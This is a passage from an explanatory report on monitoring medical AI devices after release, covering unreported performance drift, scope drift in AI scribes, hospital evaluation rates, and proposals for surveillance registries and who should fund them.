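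Monitoring after release matters more because most devices are released with little evidence of how they affect patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a review of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes such as death or readmission. For the rest, a hospital has no published patient outcomes to use as a baseline.

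### The harm that incident reports leave out

Babic and colleagues found 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices in the FDA's database for 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device. *AEGIS* quotes their review as saying that drift goes unreported because such changes "do not constitute an adverse event". Babic and colleagues concluded that the database was inadequate for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

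A loss of accuracy is hard to report because it is visible only in the totals. Suppose a sepsis alert normally misses 20 of every 100 cases and now misses 35. Each missed case looks like one the system was always liable to miss, so a nurse has no reason to report it as a malfunction. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is working.

EU law comes closer to covering this. It counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, whether or not anyone has been injured, so a manufacturer that finds drift cannot dismiss it merely because no single patient's harm can be traced to it. But incident reports are a poor way to find drift in the first place.

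Patients are unlikely to fill the gap. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families often notice ordinary safety problems early but may not know that AI was used in their care. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing safety reports. When staff use the flag, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the investigation. The flag makes known events easier to trace to a system, but it cannot reveal errors that nobody recognised.

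### Drifting outside the approved purpose

A system can also drift into work nobody approved it for. An AI scribe meant to write up what a doctor and patient said may start adding a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. Under British rules, that could move it from the lowest-risk class of device into a higher one.

The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, includes a test of this problem. The Airlock lets companies explore regulatory questions with the MHRA's advice. TORTUS AI, which makes a scribe, reported that there is no established way to detect such "scope drift". Detection relies largely on clinicians reading each note before they file it, and automation bias makes that a weak safeguard. Manufacturers certify devices in the lowest class themselves, so no outside body checks how these devices are monitored.

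TORTUS tested a filter that removes invented content from notes. The filter cut the share of text segments with such content by about 86% in simulated consultations (from 2.2% to 0.3%) but by only 55% in real ones (from 2.9% to 1.3%). This gap is a reason to distrust surveillance plans that rest on simulated tests alone. Even with the filter, at the 1.3% rate, about one in four notes of 20 segments would contain invented content if errors occurred independently.

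TORTUS ran and analysed the tests on its own product, and the MHRA says that the case studies do not represent its policy. The results support the use of such filters, but they do not show how much scope drift should require a manufacturer to seek a new approval. Until a regulator decides that, a hospital can at least restrict the scribe by switching off the template or function that produces the unapproved content.

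### How many hospitals monitor their systems

The best American figures come from a 2023 survey of hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of AI and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. About 40% of all hospitals therefore used such models and had tested their accuracy locally.

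The share of hospitals that could detect drift is probably smaller, because a hospital could count a single test before launch as an evaluation. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. In Europe, Dennstädt and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the AI Act. Although the survey measured confidence rather than monitoring, its result is consistent with many hospitals being unprepared to detect drift.

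On 3 December 2026, ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of hospitals, publish the results on dashboards and test selected devices in its own laboratory. It will recruit the hospitals until March 2027.

A shared system would help most with devices that individual hospitals use too rarely to monitor alone. Its limits depend on details that ECRI has not yet announced. Hospitals that volunteer may be better at monitoring than the rest, so the dashboards could make devices look safer than they are elsewhere. If the 12 months of data begin after recruitment ends, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028. An annual analysis would also come too late to alert a ward to a fault that started last week, so hospitals would still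 need their own charts.

### Which systems to monitor, and who should pay

Dolin and colleagues, whose two-stage test appeared earlier, want formal monitoring to be standard for medical AI. Writing for the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, Coleman and Pencina instead propose extra surveillance only for devices that are both unpredictable and of medium or high risk. They call a device unpredictable if it may give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or over time. Ordinary safety reporting, adapted to record AI problems, would cover all other devices.

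Their main argument is that resources are scarce. The FDA lacks the staff to inspect everything, few hospitals employ people who can test AI, and money spent on a harmless scheduling tool is not available for a sepsis alert. If every hospital validated every product, they argue, validation could cost more nationally than developing the products.

For systems that keep learning, Coleman and Pencina recommend that the manufacturer repeat its original tests one, three, six and 12 months after launch, and once a year after that. This takes little work because the test cases and correct answers already exist, and it would catch a model that had learned something harmful. But old test cases cannot show whether a hospital's patients, scanners or treatments have changed. For systems whose design makes their outputs inconsistent, such as those based on language models, they recommend continuously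 monitoring real results instead.

The proposal's weakness is its definition of unpredictability. A system like the Scottish breast-screening AI, which an equipment upgrade disrupted, could fall outside the extra surveillance if its training data matched the local patients. Coleman and Pencina would want staff to report errors that follow an upgrade, but staff can only report the errors they notice. They also say that an AI's performance depends heavily on local conditions, which supports some local monitoring of predictable systems too.

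A program can cheaply plot every system's alert rate each day, but checking accuracy takes clinicians' time. If a hospital audits 300 cases from each of its 20 AI systems every quarter, at three minutes a case, the audits take 1,200 hours a year, or about two-thirds of a full-time post. Auditing only the five riskiest systems takes 300 hours. The hospital can therefore chart every clinical system and reserve regular audits for those whose errors do most harm, with an extra audit when another system's chart shows a signal. Joyce and colleagues similarly suggest simple user feedback and periodic reviews for low-risk tools and closer oversight for the others.

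Coleman and Pencina consider it unrealistic to expect hospitals to fund outside testing laboratories, and think developers might absorb some of the cost and later pass it on. They propose a shared registry, run by hospitals, manufacturers and suppliers of electronic records, to which software would send summary results that don't identify patients. Manufacturers would join voluntarily, partly to avoid lawsuits.

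Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company or hospital from recording a fault, because the record is evidence against it. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for those who share safety information. The registry also has a conflict of interest, because manufacturers and hospitals would review a worrying trend before deciding whether to tell the FDA. This would spare the agency many false alarms, but it would give a manufacturer a say in whether its own product was at fault.

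Public money avoids part of that conflict, and the ECRI contract is a first American attempt to use it this way. The contract pays for collecting and publishing results, but the announcement does not mention paying hospitals for staff to investigate a signal, run the substitute workflow or call patients back. If hospitals have to cover those costs, the ones with the least money will find it hardest to act on what the dashboards show.
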